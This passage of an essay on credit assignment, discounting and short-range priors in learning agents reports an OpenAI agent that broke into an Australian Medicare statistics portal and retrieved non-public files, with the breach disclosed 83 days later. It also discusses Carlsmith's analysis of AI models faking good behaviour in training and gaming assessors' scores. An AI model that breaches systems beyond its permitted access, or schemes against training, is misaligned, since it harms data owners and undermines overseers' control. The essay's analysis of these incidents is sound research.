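Newer work on language-model agents comes closer to measuring delayed consequences. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that return a choice or a score instead of free text. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. One model, JEV, completed 70.8% of tasks with two goals that could be met in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks where one goal had to come first. It often put the mug down without heating it, because that achieved part of the goal at once.

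The researchers then used JEV to score whether each of 2,849 recorded actions in 167 episodes had helped, first from the events leading up to the action and then with more and more of what followed. They ranked the actions within each episode by score. Including the immediate result moved an action an average of 1.95 places from its original rank, and including the whole episode moved it 3.30 places.

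In one episode, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV's scores changed as follows:

| Action | Before its result | After its immediate result | After the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Going to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opening the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heating the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

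Immediate feedback made the first three judgments worse by raising the score of the premature step and lowering the scores of two useful steps, but the later events corrected those judgments.

The later information also helped when the researchers used JEV's scores to train another agent. This matters because any new text could change a model's rankings somewhat, whether or not it improved them. The agent completed 82.9% of tasks when JEV had seen whole episodes and 78.3% when JEV had seen only the events up to each action. Training on the final outcome alone gave 72.8%. On tasks where one goal had to come first, the scores from whole episodes raised success to 86.8%.

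A defender of a short-range prior can reply that the immediate result accounted for more than half of the average shift, and that every episode ended within 30 actions. Effects that arrive within 30 steps are compatible with such a prior. The experiment does count against a prior on which nearly everything important is visible after one step. Because the episodes were so short, it gives no information about effects at step 400.

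### Non-public files and an 83-day delay

One case involving a deployed system has a much longer delay. On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the 18 June date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

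Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had given the task of researching medical spending to an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and staff there first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week later. The incident led to a government taskforce and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

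OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's patient records were accessed (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Even so, one action in June had political consequences in September and after. A training score that counted only the first 30 days would have excluded those consequences, and might even have rewarded the agent for finding the data.

The lag was partly a delay in detection. The agent opened the files immediately, and a monitor that recognised the breach could have penalised it the same day. No effect on patients is known to have taken 83 days to develop. But a learner's feedback depends on what people or instruments notice, and nobody at the agency noticed the breach until an email arrived. Cyprus Mail reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed it. The case shows that delays longer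 than a typical feedback window occur in the environments where AI systems act, but not how common they are, especially since incidents reach the news because they have large consequences.

### Which environments researchers measure

The argument's main weakness is how researchers choose environments. To calculate exact solutions for BRIDGE, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete list of states, so they sometimes shortened the games to keep the list manageable. Their runs lasted between 10 and 200 steps. Liu and colleagues used episodes of at most 30 actions and describe longer tasks as an open question. Riemer and colleagues point out that researchers have to study problems small enough to work on now and hope that the results apply to larger ones.

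This kind of selection can change a decision. Suppose 1 in 5 of the environments where AI systems will act are like world L. People who build benchmarks keep 90% of the short-range environments they consider, because learners make quick progress there. They keep 1% of the others, which are slow to run and hard to solve. The share of world-L environments in the benchmark is then

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1 in 361

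If a designer used this share as the prior, the system's credence in world L would be just below the break-even point of 1 in 300, so it would skip every service. At the true share of 1 in 5, each skip loses an expected 60 units. Adding more environments chosen the same way would make the designer more confident in the wrong share.

Shortening the runs adds a different error. A 200-day run in world L looks exactly like a run in world S, so a researcher who included it would count it as short-range. No record can show a lag longer than the record, and extending a decay curve further assumes that nothing new happens after the record ends. Historical studies of effects that lasted for centuries use much longer records, but they concern human societies rather than a learner's own experience.

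Even a long record may allow tests of only short lags. De Gregorio and colleagues estimate how often every possible sequence of days occurs, so they need enough data to see each sequence. For a record of N days with two outcomes, rain or no rain, the longest sequence they can use is about log₂ N days. A century of daily records has about 36,500 days, which is enough for sequences of 15 days and a test of memory up to about 13 days. They also show that an extra day of history can fail to improve a forecast at one length but improve it at a longer one. If the system skips on random days in world L, the most recent 399 days of history don't improve a forecast of damage, but adding the 400th makes the forecast certain.

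With this method, testing for any pattern of memory up to 400 days would take a record of 2⁴⁰² days. Testing for one particular delay takes far less data. Engineers who suspect that damage follows a skip by 400 days can compare machines with and without a skip 400 days earlier, and a few dozen machines may be enough. But they need a reason to suspect that delay, and records from machines that have run for more than 400 days.

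## The argument from scarce data

Long records of late effects are hard to get, and a defender of the short-range prior can argue from this shortage. Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit assignment as learning an action's influence from a finite amount of experience. With too little experience, an estimate of a distant effect may be further from the truth than an assumption of no effect. The prior would then be worth adopting even though it is false.

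Suppose a skipped service causes 0.5 units of late damage on average, which is less than the 1 unit that a service costs. Later damage also varies between machines for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 60 units. The engineers compare the average damage in 100 machines that missed a service with the average in 100 that did not. The standard error of the difference is 60 × √(2/100), or about 8.5 units, so the estimate exceeds 1 unit about 48% of the time. A system that acted on such an estimate would service machines even though the service costs more than the damage it prevents, while a system that falsely assumed no late damage would correctly skip the service every time.

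The same noise does not justify ignoring world L. Even with one machine in each group, the standard error is only about 85 units, so a difference of 300 would almost always be visible. The larger a late effect is, the fewer long records it takes to estimate.

### One discount for planning and another for evaluation

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) makes this defence precise. It distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount, γeval, is part of the problem and specifies the true weight of later rewards. The planning discount, γ, is a setting of the algorithm. It corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

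In their model, the learner sees the complete state of the environment. It has n observations of what follows each action in each state, and uses them to estimate the transition probabilities. It then finds the policy that is best under γ, as though the estimates were exact. The *planning loss* is the expected reward that this policy gives up compared with the best policy, with both measured in the real environment under γeval, from the starting state where the gap is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

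loss ≤ Rmax [ 1/(1 − γeval) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + [ 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² ] √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are best at the planning discount for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed.

The left-hand term is the bias, the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and more data do not reduce it. The right-hand term is the estimation error, which shrinks as √n grows but increases with the horizon. Over a longer horizon, errors in the model add up across more steps. More policies could also be optimal, which makes it more likely that a bad one looks good by chance. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal (unless there are ties). As γ approaches 1, the number of policies that could be optimal rises to at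 least |A|^(|S|−2), unless the top reward is available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

We can evaluate the bound for ten states and two actions, with Rmax = 1, γeval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and |Π| at its maximum of 1,024.

| Planning horizon | Bias | Estimation error, n = 10,000 | Total | Estimation error, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
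| 10 steps | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 130.5 | 180.5 | 13.0 | 63.0 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 521.8 | 521.8 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the total is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps. With a million, it is lowest at about 96. Between these sizes, the best horizon grows as the square root of the number of observations, so 100 times as much data justifies looking ten times as far ahead. No policy can lose more than 100 units in this example, so a guarantee of losing at most 95.2 is almost worthless. The bound is more useful for showing how the best horizon changes with the amount of data.

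### The best horizon in experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested that shape on 1,000 randomly generated environments of the same size, again with γeval at 0.99. For each environment they made 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each, and planned with discounts from 0 to 0.99. The best planning discount rose with the number of runs, both on average and in almost every individual environment. Even with 50 runs, it stayed well below 0.99.

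Designers do not know the best horizon in advance, but they can estimate it by cross-validation. They build a model from part of the data, plan with several discounts, and score each policy under γeval on a model built from the rest. In the experiments, this method performed almost as well as the best fixed discount at every data size, so it is a practical way for designers to relax the assumption of short-range effects as they collect more data.

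Later systems show a similar pattern. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) uses a learned model to look a few steps ahead, then plans again after each real observation. With the model fixed after 100,000 steps of training, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. With a 20-step horizon, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the usual 6-step horizon. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every language model tested was less accurate when it predicted the next three actions instead of one.

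There are exceptions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a learner adjusted another algorithm's settings while that algorithm ran, and the main obstacle was too short a horizon. Larger discount factors reduced this problem but made learning less stable.

### Discounting as a penalty on large estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a lower discount does inside a common family of methods, *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. A TD learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward to come from each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

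e = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a little in the direction of e. Amit and colleagues proved that replacing γeval with a lower γ is equivalent to keeping γeval and adding a penalty of

((γeval − γ) / 2γ) × V(s)²

on each visit to s, once the rewards and step size are rescaled. For γeval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 × V(s)². It pulls every estimate towards zero, which is a standard way to stop a statistical model from fitting noise, known as *regularisation*. States that the learner visits less often get less of it, and states it never visits get none.

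In small grid environments, a lower discount helped most when data were few, when they covered the states evenly, and when the environment mixed slowly. The last result counts against treating the benefit as evidence for the short-range prior, because the effects of actions can last longest in slowly mixing environments. Amit and colleagues suggest that a small sample represents such an environment poorly, which makes estimates noisier. An ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters, which involves no assumption about time, worked about as well in these environments. The gain seems to come from shrinking noisy estimates, which a designer can do without assuming that late effects are absent.

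In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) object that the 2015 bound is loose because it leaves out the structure of the environment. Building on Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, they use action variation, the largest change that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. If it is zero, a learner can ignore the future without doing any worse. In world L, the complete physical state after a skip always differs from the state after a service, so action variation is at its maximum and does not justify ignoring the future.

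Lefebvre and Durand also find support for short horizons when part of the state is hidden. But their analysis assumes that the learner's summary of its history keeps all the information the history contains about the state. A system in world L that remembers only 30 days does not meet that condition.

### Why learning rules favour recent actions

The *recency heuristic* gives more credit for a reward to actions that came shortly before it. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, asked what happens to TD learning without it. They considered every rule of the form

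V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α (h₀eₜ + h₁γeₜ₊₁ + h₂γ²eₜ₊₂ + …)

where α is the step size and hᵢ sets how strongly the estimate for a state responds to an error i steps later. The weak form of the heuristic requires that the weights are never negative and never increase with i. The strong form requires them to fall at every step without reaching zero, as in the widely used weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, for λ between 0 and 1.

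Weights chosen to match the timing of an action's effects can still drive the value estimates away from their true values. A designer who knew that effects always came after one step might set h₁ to 1 and all the other weights to 0. Daley and colleagues show that this can fail even in an environment with two states and no rewards, where both true values are 0. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the estimates start at +1 and −1. From the high state, the process usually moves to the low one, where the error is positive because the estimate is too low. The delayed rule uses that error to raise the high state's estimate, which is already too high. With a step size of 1, the average update turns ±1 into ±1.21, and after ten updates the estimates are about ±6.9.

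Daley and colleagues prove that weights satisfying the weak form of the heuristic always lead to the correct values under standard conditions, although some rules that violate the heuristic slightly also converge. The weights don't need to decline steadily. In a test on a random walk with 19 states, weights that fell in stages did better than smoothly declining ones at large step sizes. Cutting the weights off after 10 or 20 steps made learning worse.

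This justifies recency as a way of updating estimates, but not the short-range prior. Each TD error contains V(s′), the estimated value of the next state, so information about a distant reward can travel back one state at a time. A TD learner that observed the 400-slot tray in the machine could follow the heuristic and still learn the full effect of a skip, if its experience included the damage.

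### The umbrella problem

The standard case where recency works badly comes from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of small tests for learning algorithms. As Arumugam and Griffiths describe it in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, the learner sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. It then goes through a series of steps, varying in length from 1 to 100, where nothing it does matters. At the end it may rain, and the learner gains reward if it has the umbrella and loses reward if it does not.

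With 100 actions and credit that fades by 10% a step, the last ten actions, which are all irrelevant, receive about 65% of the credit for the outcome, and the first receives about 3 parts in a million. Arumugam and Griffiths compare this to the fallacy of assuming that whatever came before an event caused it. In the standard version, the state keeps a record of the first choice, so TD learning can succeed eventually. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) describes the action as carried through the episode. But a rule that uses only the next error carries information back one state per run, so the first choice gets no correction until about the hundredth run.

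*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) includes a harder version, where the intermediate states look the same whichever choice the learner made, as they do for 399 days in World L. A one-step rule then gives both choices the same later value, however many runs it is trained on, because nothing in the states distinguishes the two paths until the end.

Other methods can handle a decisive first action. *RUDDER* (2018) moves the final reward back to the earlier steps it depends on. In a task where only the first action affected the expected reward, it learned significantly faster than TD learning or a method that averages the totals of whole runs. It still needed runs that reached the final reward.

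### Credit on several timescales

Language-model agents face milder forms of the umbrella problem. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose early commands change the files it has to use in later turns. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, train such agents with credit on three timescales. The long-term signal is the final outcome of the task, discounted back to each step. The short-term signal is +1 if the environment's reply shows progress, such as "You open", −1 if it shows failure, such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise. The medium-term signal looks at the last few replies. It is −1 if all of them were failures, a smaller penalty if none showed progress, and 0 otherwise. The method then computes

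adjusted return = long-term return × (1 + λ(α × short-term + β × medium-term))

and keeps the multiplier between fixed limits. Here λ, α and β set the strength of the adjustment and the importance of each signal.

With Huo and colleagues' method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 95.3 overall on the household tasks of ALFWorld, compared with 92.0 for HGPO, the method they started from, and 92.7 for GraphGPO, the best of the others. With 7 billion parameters, the score was 96.0 against GraphGPO's 95.3, a gap smaller than the variation between GraphGPO's repeated runs. The larger model's reported gain over HGPO is unreliable because the published figures for HGPO are identical at both model sizes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method chose products that matched the instructions better than those chosen by any rival, but its success rates at the two model sizes, 75.9% and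 78.9%, were below GraphGPO's 78.7% and 80.3%.

The smaller model's ALFWorld score fell to 91.0 without the medium-term signal and 91.4 without the short-term one. Both are slightly lower than the 92.0 it reached with no adjustment, so only the combination helped. The short-term signal can also be wrong in the same way as JEV's early scores, because putting a cold mug in a cabinet produces a reply that counts as progress.

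All three timescales fit inside one episode of at most 50 steps. The adjustment multiplies a return that the agent has already received, so it cannot link the agent's actions to damage that appears after the episode ends.

### Which data, and which losses

The argument from scarce data supports a provisional assumption. Engineers who keep a 10-step horizon after their data have grown a hundredfold can no longer use the 2015 bound to justify it. The new data must also contain information about distant effects. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, ten-step runs were enough for an evaluation over about 100 steps because the planner had access to the full state and could chain its one-step predictions. In world L the damage builds up unobserved, so no number of separate 30-day runs would help, and cross-validation on them would favor skipping at every planning discount.

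The bound also protects only weakly against a *trap*, a situation from which the learner can no longer reach the best long-run reward. Suppose a ten-state environment offers either 0.5 units a step forever, or 1 unit a step for eight steps and then nothing. At a planning discount of 0.9, the trap is worth about 5.7 and the steady income 5, so the planner chooses the trap even with a perfect model. At the evaluation discount of 0.99, the trap is worth about 7.7 and the steady income 50. The loss of about 42 is well within the bound, which is 95.2 for this horizon and 10,000 observations.

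Planning loss is also an average over chance outcomes, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. It leaves out whatever the learner lost while collecting its data. The theorem assumes n observations of every action in every state, including the action that leads into the trap. Engineers can get these observations in a simulator by resetting the environment 10,000 times, but with one real machine they can observe the trap only once.

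## The objection that the learner's own data cannot test the assumption

Critics of the short-range prior argue that collecting more data may not help test the assumption, because a learner trained on quick results only gets data from the period in which the competing hypotheses make the same predictions. This claim has a short proof, which also shows when the objection fails.

### Why the odds never move

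Let ν and ρ be two environments, and let h be a record of the learner's actions a₁, a₂, … and the percepts e₁, e₂, … that followed them. A percept is an observation together with its reward. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, write the probability of such a record as a product, with one factor from the policy π and one from the environment at each step:

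ν^π(h) = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | history before k) × ν(eₖ | history before k, aₖ)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on ν against ρ by the ratio of the two products. The policy's factors cancel, since the same policy chose the actions in either case. That leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × ∏ₖ [ ν(eₖ | history before k, aₖ) / ρ(eₖ | history before k, aₖ) ]

If ν and ρ give the same probability to every recorded percept, each ratio is 1 and so is their product. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however long the record is.

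Suppose the maintenance system has a million separate 30-day records, each from a freshly overhauled machine, covering about 82,000 years of operation in total. Each day's percept is equally probable in world S and world L, whether the system skipped or serviced. Two systems that started with credences of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 in world L would therefore keep those credences after seeing all the records, and would disagree as much as before.

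The overhaul matters because, without it, damage on day 10 of the record could come from a skip 390 days before the record began. The system would have no record of that skip, but the damage would still rule out world S, where no late damage occurs.

The objection also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Suppose that in world L, skipping a service raises the probability of a rattle on day 30 from 10% to 10.1%. The system would learn almost nothing from one record. But if the world is L, a million records of skipped services would typically multiply the odds on L by about 250, which would raise a credence of 1% to about 72%. A critic therefore has to show that early traces are absent from the data, not merely faint.

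The proof counts equally against a long-range prior. A system that gives world L a credence of ½ will service the machine every day, and a million 30-day records will leave that credence at ½. If the world is S, the servicing wastes 1 unit a day. So the objection shows that a million apparently harmless skips are no evidence for or against late effects. BoMAI, the boxed agent whose prior penalises memory, has the same difficulty with two hypotheses about what determines its reward.

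How far the objection holds depends on why the evidence is missing. The learner's data may end too early, the training method may not use all of it, or the learner may never take the action that would produce the evidence.

### When the record stops too early

The objection holds in full when the learner has separate 30-day records. A better learning method would not help, because the proof applies to anything a learner could infer from those records. Only evidence from outside the learner's own feedback, such as a manufacturer's records, could change the odds that the assumption is true.

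Joe Carlsmith describes a similar limit in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He defines the *incentivized episode* as the stretch of time, starting from an action, that training actively punishes a model for ignoring. Training changes a model using gradients, calculated directions of improvement for its internal numbers, and a gradient can depend only on results that have already happened. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could last at most six months. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith notes, no training process on Earth can directly punish a model for ignoring the year five trillion.

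This limits what training can penalise, but the model may still come to care about later events. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, because that goal might earn just as much in the ten minutes. Training can leave beliefs about later events similarly unconstrained. Thirty-day training pushes the maintenance system towards skipping, but it puts no direct pressure on the system's forecast for day 400, which depends on the model's design and whatever else it has learned.

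Engineers can try to get past the limit by scoring an action on its expected later results. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants a model to maximise profit over a year but doesn't have time to train it on many year-long attempts, so it rewards short-term behaviour that looks likely to be profitable. In the machine example, engineers with a credence of 1 in 100 in world L could subtract 3 units from the score of every skip, and the system would learn to service. But the 3 units come from the engineers' own credence, so training can't correct that credence if it is wrong. The model might also learn to get high scores from its assessors instead of producing the results they want. Carlsmith adds that the assessors' scores would probably be noisier than a reward based on real outcomes. An assessor might correctly judge that a company will be successful in three years and still miss the harm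 it will do to others.

### When training ignores part of the record

Now suppose that one machine runs for 800 days and a log records everything, but the score for each action still counts only the next 30 days. If the world is L and the system sometimes skips, the damage appears in the log.

The evidence is less clear-cut if machines in both worlds also break down at random on 1% of days, with the same 300 units of damage. After a skip on day 0, a breakdown on day 400 is certain in world L and has a probability of 1% in world S. If it happens, the odds on L rise by a factor of 100, from 1:99 to 100:99, just better than even. A second skip followed by a breakdown 400 days later would raise them to about 100 to 1. Two skips are therefore enough for a learner that uses the whole log and already has the 400-day hypothesis in its prior.

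The training procedure makes no such comparison. It counts the breakdown against the actions of the month before, and this misplaced blame cancels out on average, as it did with fading credit. A skip therefore still scores 1 unit better, and the system keeps learning to skip although its own log shows the harm from skipping. Here the objection applies to the scoring and not to the data, because the engineers could rescore the same log over a longer window without running the machine any further.

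Designers can also be wrong about where the credit stops. Carlsmith contrasts the incentivized episode with the *intuitive episode*, a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess, that designers reward at the end. He cites a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, training should favour taking the 1 unit, and simple policy-gradient methods learned to do so. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes learned to give the 10 units away, even though the researchers had set it to ignore reward on later days. Of five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, two gave the units away almost 90% of the time.

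Choosing between finished systems can also extend the reach of training. Suppose engineers train several systems on 30-day scores and keep the one with the best total over 800 days. In world L, a system that always services loses 800 units, while one that always skips loses 120,000 units to damage, so the choice favours servicing. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which designers have 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then select the agent that performed best in the last game. He cautions that such selection may be a much weaker influence than the gradients.

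### When the learner never takes the revealing action

Even a learner that keeps a complete record and uses all of it has only the results of what it did. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes between passive learning, which comes from the results of what we happen to do, and active learning, which comes from trying something different. We cannot learn passively about actions we never take.

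A maintenance system with a credence of 1 in 100 in world L services the machine every day. Its log will never show late damage in either world L or world S, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. In this example, it is the *long-range* belief that goes untested. A system with a credence of 1 in 1,000 skips servicing from the start. If the world is L and its log continues, it finds out on day 400, after making 120,000 units of damage unavoidable.

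The short-range belief goes untested when the late effect is a benefit. Suppose a lubricant costs 50 units a treatment, and the system has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that each treatment saves 300 units 400 days later. The expected saving is only 0.3 units, so the system doesn't buy the lubricant and never finds out whether it works.

A learner that plans ahead can include the value of what it would learn when it chooses an action. Suppose the system that services every day has a machine that will run for 1,000 days. One experimental skip has an expected net cost of 2 units. If no damage follows on day 400, the system can skip for the other 600 days, so the experiment has an expected saving of 594 units.

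Testing the lubricant is a much poorer experiment. The system would learn the result on day 400, and treatments in the machine's last 400 days would bring their benefit too late. That leaves about 200 treatments that could each gain 250 units. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that total gain is worth about 50 units, almost exactly the price of the trial. If the machine will run for only 800 days, the result would come too late to be useful. A learner that counts only 30 days of results would not buy the lubricant however long the machine runs.

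### The dogmatic prior

Some experiments look too dangerous to try. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an extreme case, which they call the dogmatic prior. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter rescale the value of a policy to the same range.

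Take any computable policy π, such as "service every day". Let ξ be the mixture of all the environments in some universal prior, weighted by their prior probabilities. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward falls to 0 and stays there forever, which they call going to hell. The dogmatic prior combines the two, for a small number ε above 0:

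ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

When ε is 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is therefore

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

after every such history h. This was also its share before any data arrived, so the agent's belief in hell never weakens. A deviation from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Theorem 7 in the paper states the result: the action that π recommends is the only optimal one as long as π has an expected value above ε under ξ. With ε at 0.01, an agent that expects a value of only 0.02 from its routine will keep to it, even if another policy would really earn close to 1.

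The dogmatic prior gives some probability to every computable environment, including the true one. That would be enough if the agent only had to predict, because data eventually outweigh a bad universal prior, but it is not enough for an agent that also acts. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) find the same gap in agents that model themselves as part of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they show that if such agents include the truth among their hypotheses, their predictions converge to it, but their policies settle into best responses to their own subjective beliefs.

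Leike and Hutter designed ν and its weight to get this result, and no sensible engineer would put 99% of a prior on a punishment for changing the routine. The construction shows that a prior can be this hard to correct, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary short-range priors are. It does explain why engineers can't count on correcting a poorly chosen prior later. As remedies, Leike and Hutter mention making the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

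### Lightning and the river

A false belief can survive without a threat as extreme as hell. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) study which false beliefs last among people who learn rationally and care about the future. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which made an accused person jump into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law works only if people believe that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawmakers used such an elaborate procedure instead of teaching people that lightning strikes criminals.

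They answer that people would soon have learned the truth about the lightning. In the model, young people start out believing what they were taught but are not certain of it. They have long lives ahead, so it is worth committing a few crimes to see what happens. Most discover that lightning has nothing to do with crime.

The belief about the river is harder to test. Someone has to accuse an innocent person, which is possible only after a crime, and crimes are rare because criminals are punished. A potential accuser would be risking death for knowledge that might be useless for years, and so never tries it. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that patient learners will discard false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal behaviour, but may keep false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away. The machine example has the same problem if the lubricant works only after a year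 without service. A system that services the machine every day would have to stop for a year before it could run the trial.

According to Fudenberg and Levine, very impatient learners choose the action with the highest immediate reward, and a wide range of false beliefs can persist among them. A system with a 30-day objective is impatient in the same way. If it also has a mistaken short-range prior, its objective gives it no reason to run the experiment that would expose the mistake.

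Random actions can provide evidence that a system would not seek deliberately. Fudenberg and Levine note that if every situation in their model came up a positive fraction of the time, superstitions could not last. Engineers can arrange this by making the system that services every day skip on a random 1 day in 1,000. At a credence of 1 in 100 in world L, the expected loss is 0.002 units a day, and the system would skip three or four times in ten years. But occasional random actions are a poor way to test anything that takes persistence. If the lubricant worked only after 30 daily treatments in a row, and the system bought it at random 1 day in 1,000, the chance of 30 consecutive purchases starting on any given day would be 1 in 10⁹⁰.

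### Delays that a learner can discover by acting

To do well in a wide range of environments, a learner has to explore persistently. Leike and colleagues propose *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner picks one environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a long period as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Each period has to cover nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, covering 99% of it takes 459 days.

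They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, provided the agent gave the true environment some prior probability. The proof gives no rate, and the agent can do a lot of damage while it learns. In world L, a system that gives L a probability of 1 in 100 will probably pick S first. It then skips for 459 days and causes 137,700 units of damage.

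Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask when a learner can reach the best long-run average reward despite its early mistakes. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best average (strictly, its upper limit) is still within reach after any finite sequence of actions. It is *value-stable* if recovery is also fast. Imagine an agent that made k arbitrary choices and then learned everything about the environment, and compare it with another that acted optimally from the start. Over the next n steps, value-stability requires that

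P( optimal agent's reward − late starter's reward > d(k, ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here d(k, ε) is the loss from the bad start, and it must become negligible compared with k as k grows. The upper bound φ on the probability of a worse result must have a finite sum over n and must not depend on what happened earlier.

World L is value-stable. However many services the system has skipped, at most 400 of those skips have yet to cause damage, so the loss from a bad start never exceeds 120,000 units. After a million days of bad choices, that is at most 0.12 units per day, and the figure keeps falling as the bad start gets longer.

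Theorem 3 of the paper states that for any countable set of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. The set could include a version of world L for every delay from 1 day to a billion days and beyond. The policy acts on one hypothesis until it gets close to the reward that the hypothesis predicts. It then tries one that predicts more, and drops it if the extra reward doesn't come. Because recovery is fast, the failed trials lose little reward relative to the time that has passed.

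This result weakens one defence of the short-range prior, that learning would be impossible without it. In principle, a learner with one unbroken record and unlimited time can learn despite strong dependence at a long lag. The result is much less useful to engineers whose machine will last ten years.

### A test that costs as much as the whole past

Unlimited time is not always enough. In Proposition 11, Ryabko and Hutter describe a family of environments with two actions, a and b. Action a always earns 1. In one environment, ν₀, action b always earns 0. In each of the others, νₛ, action b earns 0 at first and can start to earn 2 only after the agent has chosen a at least s times and has chosen b more times in a row than it has ever chosen a.

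Suppose an agent has chosen action a 1,000 times. To find out whether action b ever yields a reward, it has to choose b more than 1,000 times in a row. If no reward comes, its average reward has fallen from 1 to about ½, and it has ruled out only the environments where s is 1,000 or less. Choosing action a another 100,000 times would bring the average back up, but the next test would then take more than 101,000 steps. An agent that eventually stops testing will miss the reward from b if s is large enough. If it never stops, its average in ν₀ will repeatedly fall to ½, although it could have stayed at 1. So no policy does as well as possible in every environment of the family.

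In world L, a test takes 400 days whenever the system starts it, but in Ryabko and Hutter's family of environments, the test gets longer as the past gets longer. The loss from a bad start therefore grows in proportion to k, and the environments are not value-stable. They are still recoverable, so Ryabko and Hutter prove that some policy can get close to the best average infinitely often, though it can't stay close. They also note that removing ν₀ makes the family learnable. If the agent knows that b will eventually yield reward, it can keep testing until it does. That knowledge would have to come from the prior, since no amount of testing could establish it.

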